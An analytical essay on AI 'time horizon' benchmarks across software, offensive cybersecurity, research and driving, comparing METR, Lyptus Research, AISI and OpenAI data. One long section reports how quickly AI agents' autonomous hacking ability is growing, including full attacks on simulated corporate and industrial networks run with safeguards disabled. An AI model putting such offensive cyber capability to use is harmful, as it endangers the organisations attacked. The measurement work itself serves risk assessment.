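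The relationship between task length and difficulty also affects growth rates. For its cross-domain chart, METR measured each doubling time over roughly the period when the trend was within the benchmark's range of task lengths. LiveCodeBench covers about 4 to 80 minutes, while METR's original suite ran from one second to 16 hours. If difficulty barely rises over some stretch of lengths, that stretch would dominate the doubling time of a benchmark with a narrow range and have much less effect on one with a wide range. Comparing doubling times over the same range of lengths would avoid part of the problem, but only if difficulty rises with length in the same way in both domains.

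Driving horizons are easier to interpret. If failures are equally likely at every moment of a drive, doubling the horizon halves the failures per hour, whether it goes from 10 minutes to 20 or from 10 hours to 20. A 20-month doubling time therefore means that failures per hour halve every 20 months. Doubling a software horizon has no such fixed meaning, so the doubling times of seven months for software and 20 months for driving don't show that driving ability improved a third as fast.

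The flat stretch does not undermine the long software trend, and Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that horizons grew exponentially. When they estimated each model's general ability on METR's tasks without converting it into minutes, the rescaled estimates matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996). METR's chart may therefore track overall ability better than it tracks time, and its labels in minutes may be least reliable in the flat stretch. Nobody knows whether difficulty keeps rising steadily for tasks longer than about 30 hours, the limit of the current suite.

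### Stable growth rates, uncertain levels

ErnestScribbler's reanalysis keeps METR's straight-line assumption but treats the human times as uncertain. Carrying that uncertainty through to the final results widened the horizons' confidence intervals by 14%. The reanalysis also found that horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 while doubling times barely changed, which helps show which differences between domains are large enough to trust.

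If the human times in two domains are both wrong by a factor of 2.3, in opposite directions, the ratio between their horizons is wrong by a factor of 5.3. A measured 50-fold gap might then really be ninefold, which is still large, but a domain with a measured horizon of 50 minutes could actually be ahead of one with 200. METR's range of 50 to more than 200 minutes for software, mathematics and science therefore does not reliably rank them.

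The doubling time for driving, 20 months, would still be much longer than the seven months for software if either changed by 10%. But ErnestScribbler tested only METR's suite, and doubling times are less reliable when they come from benchmarks with narrower ranges of task length and rougher estimates of human time.

Projecting growth rates forward is even riskier. *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* (Moss, 2026) fitted four growth curves to METR's data, and they matched past results equally well but gave very different forecasts. METR's dataset is the richest, so the data from the other domains, which cover only a handful of models each, are also too little to distinguish these curves.

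If METR's stronger contractors took the harder tasks, the recorded task lengths span too narrow a range, and software horizons are growing faster than METR estimates. This is the one bias that ErnestScribbler couldn't test.

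## Offensive cybersecurity measured on its own tasks

METR's software suite contains some security tasks, but METR combines them with programming and machine learning tasks and reports one time horizon for the whole suite. Other researchers have measured hacking separately, and it now has more published time horizons than any other skill that could cause serious harm.

Sean Peters, a software engineer, made the first estimate in a self-funded study in July 2025. *AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity* (Peters, 2025) applied METR's method to five sets of hacking and command-line tasks. Peters writes in *3 months career transition into AI safety research software engineering* that the project led to Lyptus Research, a non-profit that published a larger study in 2026. Clark (2026) quotes that study's main results in *Import AI 452*. The third series comes from the UK government's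 AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests AI models and published *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* in May 2026.

| | Peters | Lyptus Research | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 552, from five benchmarks | 291, drawing on seven benchmarks | AISI's own exercises, up to 12 hours long |
| Human times | Mostly estimates made with AI help | Estimates calibrated by ten professionals | Timed experts for over a third, expert estimates for the rest |
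| Success rate | 50% | 50% | 80% |
| Limit per task | 15 or 25 actions on the harder tasks | 2 million tokens | 2.5 million tokens |
| Horizon | 6 minutes (mid-2025) | 3.2 hours (February 2026) | 16 minutes (Claude Sonnet 4.5) |
| Doubling time | About 5 months | 9.8 months since 2019, 5.7 since 2024 | 8 months, later revised to 4.7 |

A token is a word or part of a word, and a token budget caps how much text a model may read and write during a task. The longest of the three horizons in the table is 32 times the shortest, but the models come from different dates and ran under different limits.

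### Six minutes in July 2025

About two thirds of Peters's tasks require a single command at a text terminal, which takes a person between one second and four minutes. The rest come from capture-the-flag competitions, where contestants look for a hidden piece of text, the flag, in a system built for the contest. Some of these competitions are for school students, and others are for the world's best teams.

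Peters had real human times only for the 40 tasks from CyBench, a collection of professional-level competition problems. For these he used the time at which the first team submitted the flag. He estimated the times for the other competition tasks with help from an AI model, using CyBench tasks as reference points.

A commenter on LessWrong pointed out that the first team to solve a problem is the fastest of all the teams, so its time is shorter than a typical expert's. The team may also have had several people working at once. Peters agreed this could be a large part of why his horizons were so short. If a typical professional needs ten times the recorded time, the six-minute horizon becomes an hour.

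Peters compared his result with METR's software horizon of about an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a February 2025 model, and described it as a tenth as long. His tests included o3, which METR put at about 110 minutes on software. The measured gap for models released in April 2025 was therefore about 18-fold.

Many of the tasks had probably been in the models' training data, and Peters caught models searching the web for published solutions until he restricted their network access. Both problems would lengthen the measured horizons, while the limit of 15 or 25 actions would shorten them. Each model also tried each task only once, and o4-mini, a small model, came out slightly ahead of o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Peters thought this was most likely luck, but the same commenter replied that o4-mini often matches larger models on technical tests.

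### Ten professionals and a new scale

Peters listed most of these faults in a follow-up note and set out to fix them with Jack Payne, who led the extension. They wanted several attempts per task, times from security professionals, and long tasks that did not all come from competitions. They planned to add CVE-Bench and CyberGym, benchmarks based on real software vulnerabilities.

In the finished study, the 50% horizon was 3.1 hours for GPT-5.3 Codex and 3.2 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. Both models lie above the study's trend lines, so growth may have been faster at the end of the period than the 5.7-month doubling time suggests.

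A horizon of 3.2 hours is 32 times as long as one of six minutes, or five doublings, and the models are only about ten months apart. At five months per doubling, Peters's horizon would have reached 24 minutes by February 2026 and 3.2 hours in about May 2027.

Some of the extra growth was real. Peters's follow-up cites OpenAI's results on CVE-Bench, where GPT-5 solved 40% of tasks at its launch in August 2025 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max solved 80% in November. With METR's usual slope of 0.6, that improvement would mean the horizon doubled three times in about three months. But Lyptus found much slower growth over its whole set of tasks, with a doubling time of 5.7 months. At that rate, the horizon would double slightly less than twice in ten months. Changes in method would then account for the remaining factor of about nine, or somewhat less if the latest models really were improving faster than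 the trend.

The new human times could account for much of that factor. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, a summary of the Lyptus study, gives a range for each benchmark that Peters had also used:

| Benchmark | Peters's human times | Lyptus's human times |
|---|---|---|
| CyBashBench | 1 to 30 s | 5 s to 5.6 min |
| NL2Bash | 4 s to 4 min | 9.5 s to 18 min |
| InterCode-CTF | 10 s to 10 min | 4.5 to 41 min |
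| NYU CTF | 2 min to 6 h | 35 min to 6.8 h |
| CyBench | 2 min to 25 h | 37 min to 6.3 h |

Lyptus used fewer tasks overall, and dropping the easiest ones would raise the bottom of a range but not the top. The longest InterCode-CTF task went from 10 minutes to 41, so the professionals must have judged at least some tasks to take much longer than Peters had thought. The geometric midpoint of the range rises about twofold for CyBench and almost elevenfold for InterCode-CTF.

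The new times also cover a narrower range. The longest CyBench task is 750 times as long as the shortest in Peters's data and ten times as long in Lyptus's. A narrower range makes measured growth slower, just as a wider range made it faster on SWE-bench Verified. This may be why Peters found a doubling time of five months for models since 2019 and Lyptus found 9.8 months.

The two studies disagree most about the oldest models. If Peters's trend line reaches six minutes in June 2025 and doubles every five months, GPT-2's horizon would be about 0.03 seconds. That is far shorter than any task he tested, and he scored GPT-2 and GPT-3 zero on all the competition tasks without running them. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, Lyptus puts GPT-2 at 30 seconds, about 900 times Peters's figure. For models since 2024, the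 doubling times are much closer, at about five months for Peters and 5.7 for Lyptus.

### What a larger token budget does

Lyptus gave each model 2 million tokens per task. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.3 Codex's horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours when Lyptus raised the limit to 10 million on the same tasks. That increase is almost 1.8 doublings, or ten months of progress at the recent growth rate Lyptus measured.

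But the larger budget may not explain all of the 3.4-fold increase that Lyptus found. Lyptus kept the earlier successes and re-ran only the tasks that the model had failed, which could lengthen the horizon even without a larger budget. With a slope of 0.6, a second attempt at the old budget would make the horizon 2.8 times longer if attempts were independent. However, models on METR's suite usually get the same result each time they try a task, so the effect of the retry is probably well below 2.8-fold. Measuring it would require a second run at 2 million tokens.

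AISI has stronger evidence that the token budget matters. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* tested seven models, released between August 2024 and February 2026, on two cyber ranges, simulated networks where an agent must carry out a whole attack. Performance rose in proportion to the logarithm of the computing used during the attempt and showed no sign of levelling off. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens here, 40 times the limit in its horizon tests.

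A fixed token budget keeps models comparable but can understate growth. AISI finds that newer models gain disproportionately from more tokens, so the same cap limits them more than older ones. If the larger budget had added 1.8 doublings to the time horizons of Lyptus's newest models and nothing to those from early 2024, the estimated recent doubling time would fall from 5.7 months to about four. This is an extreme case, since older models would probably have gained something too.

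Any report of a 50% horizon for hacking should therefore state the token budget. An attacker can use more than 2 million tokens, so a horizon measured at that limit is closer to a lower bound than to an estimate of what the model could do with a larger budget.

### AISI's two revisions

AISI wrote its own tasks, which cover skills such as finding weaknesses in web applications and figuring out how a compiled program works. The tasks are self-contained and test only some of what a real attack requires. AISI's human times are the most reliable of the three series, because it timed experts on more than a third of the tasks.

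AISI's 16-minute horizon for Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, is much shorter than Lyptus's 3.2 hours mainly because AISI requires 80% success. With a slope of 0.6, AISI's 50% horizon would be about 80 minutes. Extending Lyptus's recent trend back from 3.2 hours to September 2025 gives about 100 minutes. The two estimates are close, given that the studies used different tasks and experts, and both are far above the roughly 12 minutes that Peters's trend would give. This supports the view that Peters's human times were too short.

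In November 2025, AISI estimated that cyber horizons doubled every eight months, at both the 50% and the 80% success rate. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months for the period since reasoning models arrived in late 2024. Leaving out any one model changes the newer estimate to between 4.1 and 5.0 months. AISI treats the change from eight months as an acceleration, but it also says that its historical estimates rest on even fewer models, so the eight-month figure may have been wrong when AISI made it.

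Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then scored well above both trend lines. AISI's six longest tasks each take experts between eight and 12 hours. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 did the same on five of them, and on the sixth once AISI removed the token cap.

With so few failures, the data barely constrain the curve. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* describes a chart on which AISI's horizons run up to four days, eight times the length of the longest task. AISI says that it can't tell whether the two models mark a new trend or a single jump, and that it couldn't calculate horizons at all without the cap. It also has few timed human attempts at the six longest tasks, where the latest estimates depend on them most.

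### Readings after May 2026

No new cyber time horizon seems to have appeared since AISI's in May. The later evidence is mostly success rates and results on cyber ranges. AISI doesn't convert the range results to horizons because it had only two ranges in May.

One range, a simulated corporate network with 32 steps, would take an expert about 20 hours. In May, Mythos Preview completed it in six of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in three. No model had completed the other range, an industrial control system, before Mythos Preview did so in three of ten attempts. That range has only seven steps, so step count is a poor measure of difficulty. Mythos Preview's six successes on the 20-hour range are only weak evidence of a 50% horizon above 20 hours, because they come from a single task with a much larger token budget and no defenders on the network.

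*Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) reports a joint British and American assessment of Kimi K3, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run). In that July assessment, Kimi K3 completed the 32-step attack in one of ten attempts, while the strongest closed models completed it in six or seven. AISI also found that, on 70 of its narrower tasks, another open-weight model, GLM-5.2, performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, which had come out four months earlier. Lyptus had estimated a lag of 5.7 months using an earlier GLM model. A lag of four to six months is about one doubling time, so whatever level the best closed model reaches becomes available without its developer's controls after roughly that delay.

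AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports results on a harder range, which simulates a company doing sensitive research, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. Both Astra models solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports medians for each successful model. GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours and cost $429. These hours are the models' running times, not time horizons, and the results include no times for human experts.

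The median attack run used 29 times the 2.5 million tokens that AISI allows for a narrow task in its horizon tests. A model stopped at that cap would have counted as a failure.

AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and no human defenders were watching the network. A configuration mistake also gave the models an easier starting position than AISI had intended. Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre, which helped review the range's design, warned against taking the test as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation. But AISI expects that better tools, more tokens or a human guiding the agent could improve the results.

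### Would someone watching only software have seen this coming?

According to *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026), AISI suggested in April 2026 that hacking skill may be a by-product of general gains in autonomy, reasoning and coding. Similar growth rates support this. AISI calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months for METR's 80% software horizons since late 2024, compared with its own estimate of 4.7 months for hacking.

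The levels are harder to compare, because each row of the table below uses a different cyber study.

| Models released | Cyber horizon | Software horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 6 min (o4-mini, Peters) | About 110 min (o3) | 18 |
| August and September 2025, at 80% success | 16 min (Claude Sonnet 4.5, AISI) | 25 min (GPT-5) | 1.6 |
| February 2026 | 3.2 h (Claude Opus 4.6, Lyptus) | 12 h (Claude Opus 4.6) | 3.8 |
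| Spring 2026 | Beyond AISI's range (Mythos Preview) | At least 16 h (Mythos Preview) | Unknown |

The ratio changes mostly because the human times do, so it doesn't show that hacking nearly caught up with software during 2025 and then fell behind again. The February figures are better because they compare the same model on both kinds of task, but METR's interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. Even if Lyptus's figure were exact, the true ratio could be anywhere from 1.6 to 21.

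In July 2025, a forecast of the cyber horizon for February 2026 would have been more accurate if it were based on software tasks than on hacking tasks. Applying the seven-month software doubling time to o3's 110-minute software horizon, and assuming that hacking was no harder for AI than programming, would have given 4.9 hours. Applying the five-month doubling time from Peters's study to its six-minute cyber horizon would have given 24 minutes. Lyptus's result was 3.2 hours, so the software forecast would have been about 50% too high and the hacking forecast too low by a factor of eight.

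The software forecaster was partly lucky, because she had no evidence that the two levels were similar and she used a growth rate that was already too slow for recent software models. If she had divided by Peters's 18-fold gap, which would have seemed sensible, she would have predicted about 16 minutes. A rough measurement in the dangerous domain can therefore be worse than none if people use it to discount the software figure.

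On METR's original suite, Claude Opus 4.5 was the first model to pass a time horizon of 3.2 hours on software tasks, in November 2025. Opus 4.6 reached that level on Lyptus's hacking tasks in February 2026, so the software result would have given two to three months' notice. On METR's revised suite, GPT-5 also passes 3.2 hours, which would extend the notice to six months, but METR didn't publish that revision until January 2026.

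Software's short lead over hacking disappears when the model is given more tokens. GPT-5.3 Codex's 10.5-hour hacking horizon from the re-run at 10 million tokens also dates from February 2026. The best software horizon two months earlier was about six hours, for GPT-5.2, so on these figures software had not reached 10.5 hours before hacking did.

A smooth trend is also a poor guide to when models will begin to succeed at a particular class of difficult tasks. Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* describes the security company's internal tests, in which frontier models scored near zero on the hardest group of tasks until mid-2025 and about 60% by late autumn. Over roughly that period, the best software horizon rose from 110 to 289 minutes. With a slope of 0.6, that increase would raise a success rate of 3% to about 7%. Some of the jump in Irregular's tests may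 come from better tools, since both the models and the supporting software differed at each date, but a forecast based on the software chart would have missed it either way.

Better tools also change what people can do with AI. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes an experiment in which people had eight hours to attempt hard capture-the-flag challenges using August 2025 models as chatbots. Both novices and technical users found the challenges very difficult. RAND reports that people without any security training can now solve all of them with AI agents. Software and cyber horizons would not have shown this difference between chatbots and agents, because both are measured on agents working alone.

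From the software trend, a reader in 2025 could have predicted that day-long hacking tasks were probably a year or two away, and would have been roughly right. They could not have predicted the date to within a few months, which is the precision a developer needs if its safety policy requires stronger protections at a set level of cyber ability. Tests of hacking itself take time to prepare. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy, and that a model solved it the first time AISI used it. Someone who started building such a test only when software passed 3.2 hours would have finished it after hacking had passed 3.2 hours too.

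## Tasks that need judgement and tasks from real work

Horizons also differ widely within research and within software, which the comparisons so far have treated as one domain. They depend on how tidy a task is and how well the people who set the human completion time already know the work. The original software study found early signs of both effects, and data from inside AI companies have since given a better idea of their size.

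### The same issues, timed by two groups of people

Kwa and colleagues found that models' results on issues from METR's own code fitted the contractors' times, which were 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers'. A horizon of 110 minutes in contractor time is therefore only 6 to 22 minutes in maintainer time. If horizons double every seven months, closing that gap would take 16 to 29 months. So the choice of reference group matters about as much as the two-year lag METR found between software and computer use. The range is rough because the check covered only a small set of issues from one organisation.

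The factor may also shrink as tasks get longer. Suppose a newcomer needs two hours to learn a codebase before starting any task. A fix that takes the maintainer 10 minutes takes the newcomer 130, or 13 times as long, but a project that takes the maintainer eight hours takes the newcomer ten, or 1.25 times as long. If real work were like this, horizons in maintainer time would catch up with horizons in contractor time as models moved to longer projects. But long projects may also require more background knowledge, which would keep the factor high.

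Messiness has a smaller effect per step. Each extra point on the study's messiness scale lowers a model's success rate by about 8 percentage points. For a model with a success rate near 50% and the usual slope of 0.6, one extra point shortens the horizon by about 30%, and three cut it to roughly a third.

Kwa and colleagues also read failed attempts to see what went wrong. GPT-4 repeated an action that didn't work in 12 of 31 failures, while o1 did so in 2 of 32. Half of o1's failures came from abandoning the task too early, compared with about a quarter of GPT-4's. Because o1 failed on harder tasks, these counts don't show that it gave up more readily. Agents still struggled when they got no clear feedback or had to look for information they hadn't been given.

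In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin uses METR's own list of differences between its tasks and real ones to argue that the chart is almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace knowledge workers. For example, very few of the tasks punish mistakes, and automatic scoring leaves little room for value judgements. This is a strong objection to using the horizon to measure what AI can do in a job. It is a weaker objection to the growth rate, because models improved about as fast on the messier half of the tasks as on the cleaner half, with no sign of a plateau.

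But even the messier half of the tasks is tidy compared with most jobs, and Kwa and colleagues don't rule out a meaningfully slower trend on the work that software engineers actually do. Epoch AI found a recent acceleration on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. It also cautions that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

### METR's longer tasks

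METR's update of 20 November 2026 dealt with two of these problems, the shortage of long tasks and the lack of tasks that need judgement. In it, Kinniment and colleagues used a new suite of longer tasks, Time Horizon 2, to test publicly available models on abilities that could speed up AI research.

*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a working week. The report puts the doubling time at roughly 3.6 months (about 110 days). That is longer than the 89 days that Time Horizon 1.1 gave for models released since 2024, but almost the same as the 109 days from the original suite.

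The two results fit METR's earlier figures. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours in February 2026. Doubling every 3.6 months from there gives 46 hours by September, when GPT-6 Astra came out. But Opus 4.6's horizon could have been anywhere from 5 to 66 hours, so many other growth rates would also have fit.

Adding more long tasks should make the estimates steadier. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have moved the estimate for Opus 4.6 from about 14.5 hours to 8 or 20. But timing people on long tasks is expensive. At METR's minimum rate of $50 an hour, one attempt at a 160-hour task costs $8,000, and Lee doubted that many experienced programmers would take weeks away from their jobs to do it. Longer horizons therefore rely more on human times that are estimated rather than measured.

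### Designing evaluations and scoring arguments

Newsroom America, relaying an account in MIT Technology Review, describes two of METR's tests of judgement. In one, models had to design new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In the other, models rated philosophical arguments and did it less well than people.

The result on evaluation design is striking because METR's staff design evaluations for a living and know which designs they would use. If a model had an even chance of producing a useful design each time, the chance of ten failures in a row would be about one in a thousand. So even a small test could show that designing evaluations is much harder for models than checkable tasks of the same length, as long as competent people usually pass. But METR's researchers would surely reject some human proposals too, and the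 result would be much easier to interpret if we knew how many.

The test can't provide a time horizon for judgement because there were no successes. Without any, the fitted horizon shrinks towards zero, just as a perfect score makes it infinite. At most, the failures suggest that the horizon is shorter than the time a person needs to design a useful evaluation.

The philosophy test also suggests that the time a task takes people may poorly predict how hard it is for models, as was the case for questions about videos. Rating an argument probably takes a person minutes, but models with horizons of days on checkable work still did worse than people. A better measure for such tasks might be how closely a model's ratings agree with those of experts.

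Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks. He said a fuller understanding would take much more work.

### Tasks that OpenAI's researchers give to agents

METR wrote or selected its tasks for testing. *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI's 18 November update to a September report, includes success rates on work that the company's researchers gave to coding agents as part of their jobs. Between March and October, the estimated rate at which agents completed tasks on their own rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks that would take four to eight.

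The averages don't show the large differences between kinds of work. Three of the rates in the table below come from OpenAI, and the other two come from a Russian-language news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

| Kind of task | Completed without human help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
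| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code for systems that run and serve models | 25% |

All five come from the work of a single research organisation, and at least four involve software. Differences in task length may explain some of the spread, since answering a question is usually quicker than building an environment. But launching a training run doesn't sound like it would take much longer than monitoring one, and agents completed fewer than half as many of the launches.

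Success rates also vary across broader categories. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports rates for August to October of 69% on communication, 58% on analysis and 43% on building research infrastructure. Infrastructure has the lowest rate even though it consists largely of programming, the skill on which the best-known horizon trend is based.

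### A 33-fold gap

In *The Real World vs the Graphs* (November 2026), the technology writer Ramez Naam argues that data like these show AI to be far less capable than the benchmark trends suggest. He puts the 80% horizon on real research tasks at about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google, which released a similar chart with its Gemini 4 Argon model. By his estimate, the benchmark trend gives horizons 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's.

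Naam estimates the benchmark horizon using a rule of thumb that METR's 80% horizon doubles with every five points on Epoch AI's capabilities index. His 33-fold gap implies a benchmark horizon of almost nine hours. METR's new results support a similar figure. If the best models have a 50% horizon of one working week, and 80% horizons are about a fifth as long, their 80% horizon is roughly eight hours.

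OpenAI's two length bands allow a rough check of the other side. The table below shows the result of fitting METR's curve to the two bands' success rates, treating every task as if its length were the geometric midpoint of its band (about 2.8 or 5.7 hours).

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
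| Slope (β) | 0.69 | 0.46 |
| 50% horizon | 51 min | 2 h 13 min |
| 80% horizon | 13 min | 16 min |

The October figure matches Naam's 16 minutes, but partly by luck. He adjusted OpenAI's results upwards to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faults in the agents' tools, while the table uses unadjusted results. Its 80% horizons are also far below the two-hour tasks where the curve starts. If October's 35% had been 33% or 37%, the 80% horizon would have been 24 or 10 minutes, while the 50% horizon would have moved by less than ten minutes. Naam's reading is plausible, but much less certain than the claim that OpenAI's agents have a 50% horizon of roughly two hours on this work.

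At 50% success, METR's time horizon is about a working week and OpenAI's is two hours. That gap is about 18-fold, roughly half the gap at 80%. OpenAI's curve is shallower, so moving from 50% to 80% shortens its horizon by a factor of eight, compared with five for METR's. Mixing very different kinds of work could produce this shallow slope, because agents will fail at some short tasks of a difficult kind and succeed at long tasks of an easy kind.

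Impossible requests also lower measured time horizons more at the 80% success rate. If a fifth of the tasks that researchers hand over have no solution, even a perfect agent would complete only 80% of them, however short they were. Naam therefore needed to adjust for impossible requests, and his result depends heavily on the size of that adjustment.

### What else differs besides the tasks

METR's human times come from skilled people who are new to the task. OpenAI estimates the human work a task would require inside the company, where the people doing it usually know the code and the purpose of the experiment. If those estimates assume insiders, applying the factor of 5 to 18 from METR's repository check would raise the 16 minutes to between 80 minutes and almost five hours. The gap to Naam's benchmark figure would then fall from 33-fold to about two- to sevenfold.

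Naam estimates this effect at up to tenfold, which leaves a gap of a little over threefold. He treats familiarity as a reason to distrust the benchmark. But if OpenAI's agents do as well on tasks that take insiders 16 minutes as METR's do on tasks that take outsiders several hours, the agents are about equally capable, and the two charts measure the work in different units. Employers care about insider time because it indicates how much of an existing employee's day an agent could take over.

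The two sources also differ in how much human help agents can get. METR's agents get instructions meant to be complete and then work alone, while a researcher at OpenAI can watch an agent and step in. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents*, which covers the September report, says that tasks of four to eight hours still needed someone to intervene more than half the time. Answering one question might take a researcher a minute and save the rest of the job, but the agent would no longer have completed the task on its own. Some researchers may also step in before an agent could notice its own mistake.

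METR chose a fixed set of tasks, whereas OpenAI's researchers decide what to delegate. As agents improve, the researchers may delegate harder tasks of the same length, which would hide some of the progress. They may also learn what agents are good at and stop giving them tasks they can't do, which would exaggerate the progress. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that part of the improvement since March may come from changes in what researchers delegate.

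### Is the gap widening?

Naam's claim about growth is more important than his claim about levels, because exponential growth would soon make up for even a large constant gap. He argues that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend predicts. He also compares this horizon with the original AI 2027 scenario, a 2025 forecast of very rapid AI progress, and says the scenario overestimates the length of real tasks AI can do by a factor of more than 100. The scenario's forecasts have since been updated.

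The rough calculation above supports him for the 80% horizon, which rose by only about 30% from March to October. The 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold over the same period, doubling every five months. At METR's new doubling time of 3.6 months, a benchmark horizon would have grown 3.8-fold. The gap would therefore have tripled at 80% and widened by about half at 50%.

But most of this difference comes from the change in slope, which is hard to measure well with only two length bands. If the slope stayed at 0.6 throughout, the shorter band would give a doubling time of 4.0 months and the longer band 3.3 months. METR's 3.6 months lies between them, and the gap would not be widening. Success rates on tasks of a few minutes would settle this. If agents still fail about as many of those tasks as they did in March, Naam is right that reliability has barely improved, even though agents now finish far more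 of the long tasks.

OpenAI's data for general ability don't show a slowdown. The Russian report says OpenAI's internal version of the capabilities index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with Epoch AI's estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024. By Naam's rule of five points per doubling, benchmark horizons would double every 3.7 months at OpenAI's rate and every 4.3 months at Epoch AI's.

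METR had already conceded part of Naam's case in its January note on the limits of time horizons, where it warned that many people overstate how precise the measurements are and draw conclusions that the evidence doesn't fully support. Naam credits METR with understanding the difference between its tasks and real work and with trying to improve its tests. The remaining dispute is over how much we can infer from the benchmark trend about the speed of AI research.

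### Unreliable agents can still save time

OpenAI's researchers use the agents heavily, even though the agents' 80% horizon is only 16 minutes. At list prices, the median researcher's use cost $2,400 a day in October, up 62% in a month. According to Infobae, two thirds of researchers ran four or more agents at once at peak times, and 27 of 28 said they would rather work with the newest internal model than with a mid-career engineer helped by a 2024 model.

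An agent can be worth using at success rates well below 80% if its work is quick to check. Suppose an agent has a 46% chance of completing a task that would take a researcher three hours. Delegating the task saves her an average of 83 minutes, minus the time she spends writing the request and checking the result. If those take 15 minutes, she saves more than an hour on average, but if they take an hour and a half, doing the task herself would be faster. TechRadar notes that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that need substantial correction, so checking isn't always quick.

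This helps explain how short horizons on real tasks can coexist with evidence of faster research. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* describes an 11-week METR investigation of Anthropic's internal data. METR's best guess was that, by October 2026, Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI in research.

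The finding is weaker evidence than it sounds, because it covers abilities that are easy to measure and Anthropic redacted most of METR's reasoning about what caused the acceleration. Rodriguez says METR ruled out extra computing power as the cause, but Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that higher spending and other inputs appear to account for much of the acceleration. METR measured how fast Anthropic's models improved, not how long a research task they can complete alone.

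Choosing what to research remains mostly human work. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents had taken on more work at every stage of research by August but still rarely did high-level planning. Infobae reports that OpenAI's pretraining researchers credited people with every central idea behind GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, they said they worked out some ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and one researcher credited it with key insights. The post-training and safety monitoring researchers credited people with all of their ideas for both models.

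## Why some domains move together and others do not

Horizons in software, hacking, contest mathematics and computer use have all doubled every few months, although computer use started far behind. The horizon for driving grew much more slowly, and models did badly on METR's recent tests of judgement despite their long software horizons. One explanation is that most scores depend on a single general ability, so horizons rise together and the initial gaps between them remain. Another is that horizons rise together in the domains that developers choose to train models on at the same time.

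Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* calls these possibilities the "deep" world and the "contingent" world. In a deep world, developers can only raise one underlying ability, which improves the model at everything. In a contingent world, each skill takes separate work, but developers do all of it because customers want models with many skills. Benchmark scores look much the same in both worlds, so it is hard to tell which one we are in.

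### One factor behind most scores

Researchers use factor analysis, a method from intelligence testing, to look for a general ability in AI models. They make a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, and calculate how strongly the columns correlate. They then find the weighted combination of scores that accounts for the most variation between models, called the first factor. If it accounts for nearly all the variation, a single number per model is enough to predict its score on any of the benchmarks.

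The first factor is usually large. In the data behind Epoch AI's capabilities index, it captures about half of the variance. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found 90% for 19 models on five popular benchmarks, with only 6.6% for the second factor. Other estimates fall in between. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports 75% for 156 models on ten benchmarks, *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) reports almost 70%, and *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023) reports 65.6% over 12 tests. However, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023) found three sizeable factors, which explained 33%, 31% and 17% of the variance.

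A benchmark's subject also has only a modest effect on how it ranks models. Epoch AI compared how benchmarks rank the same models and found a median correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories.

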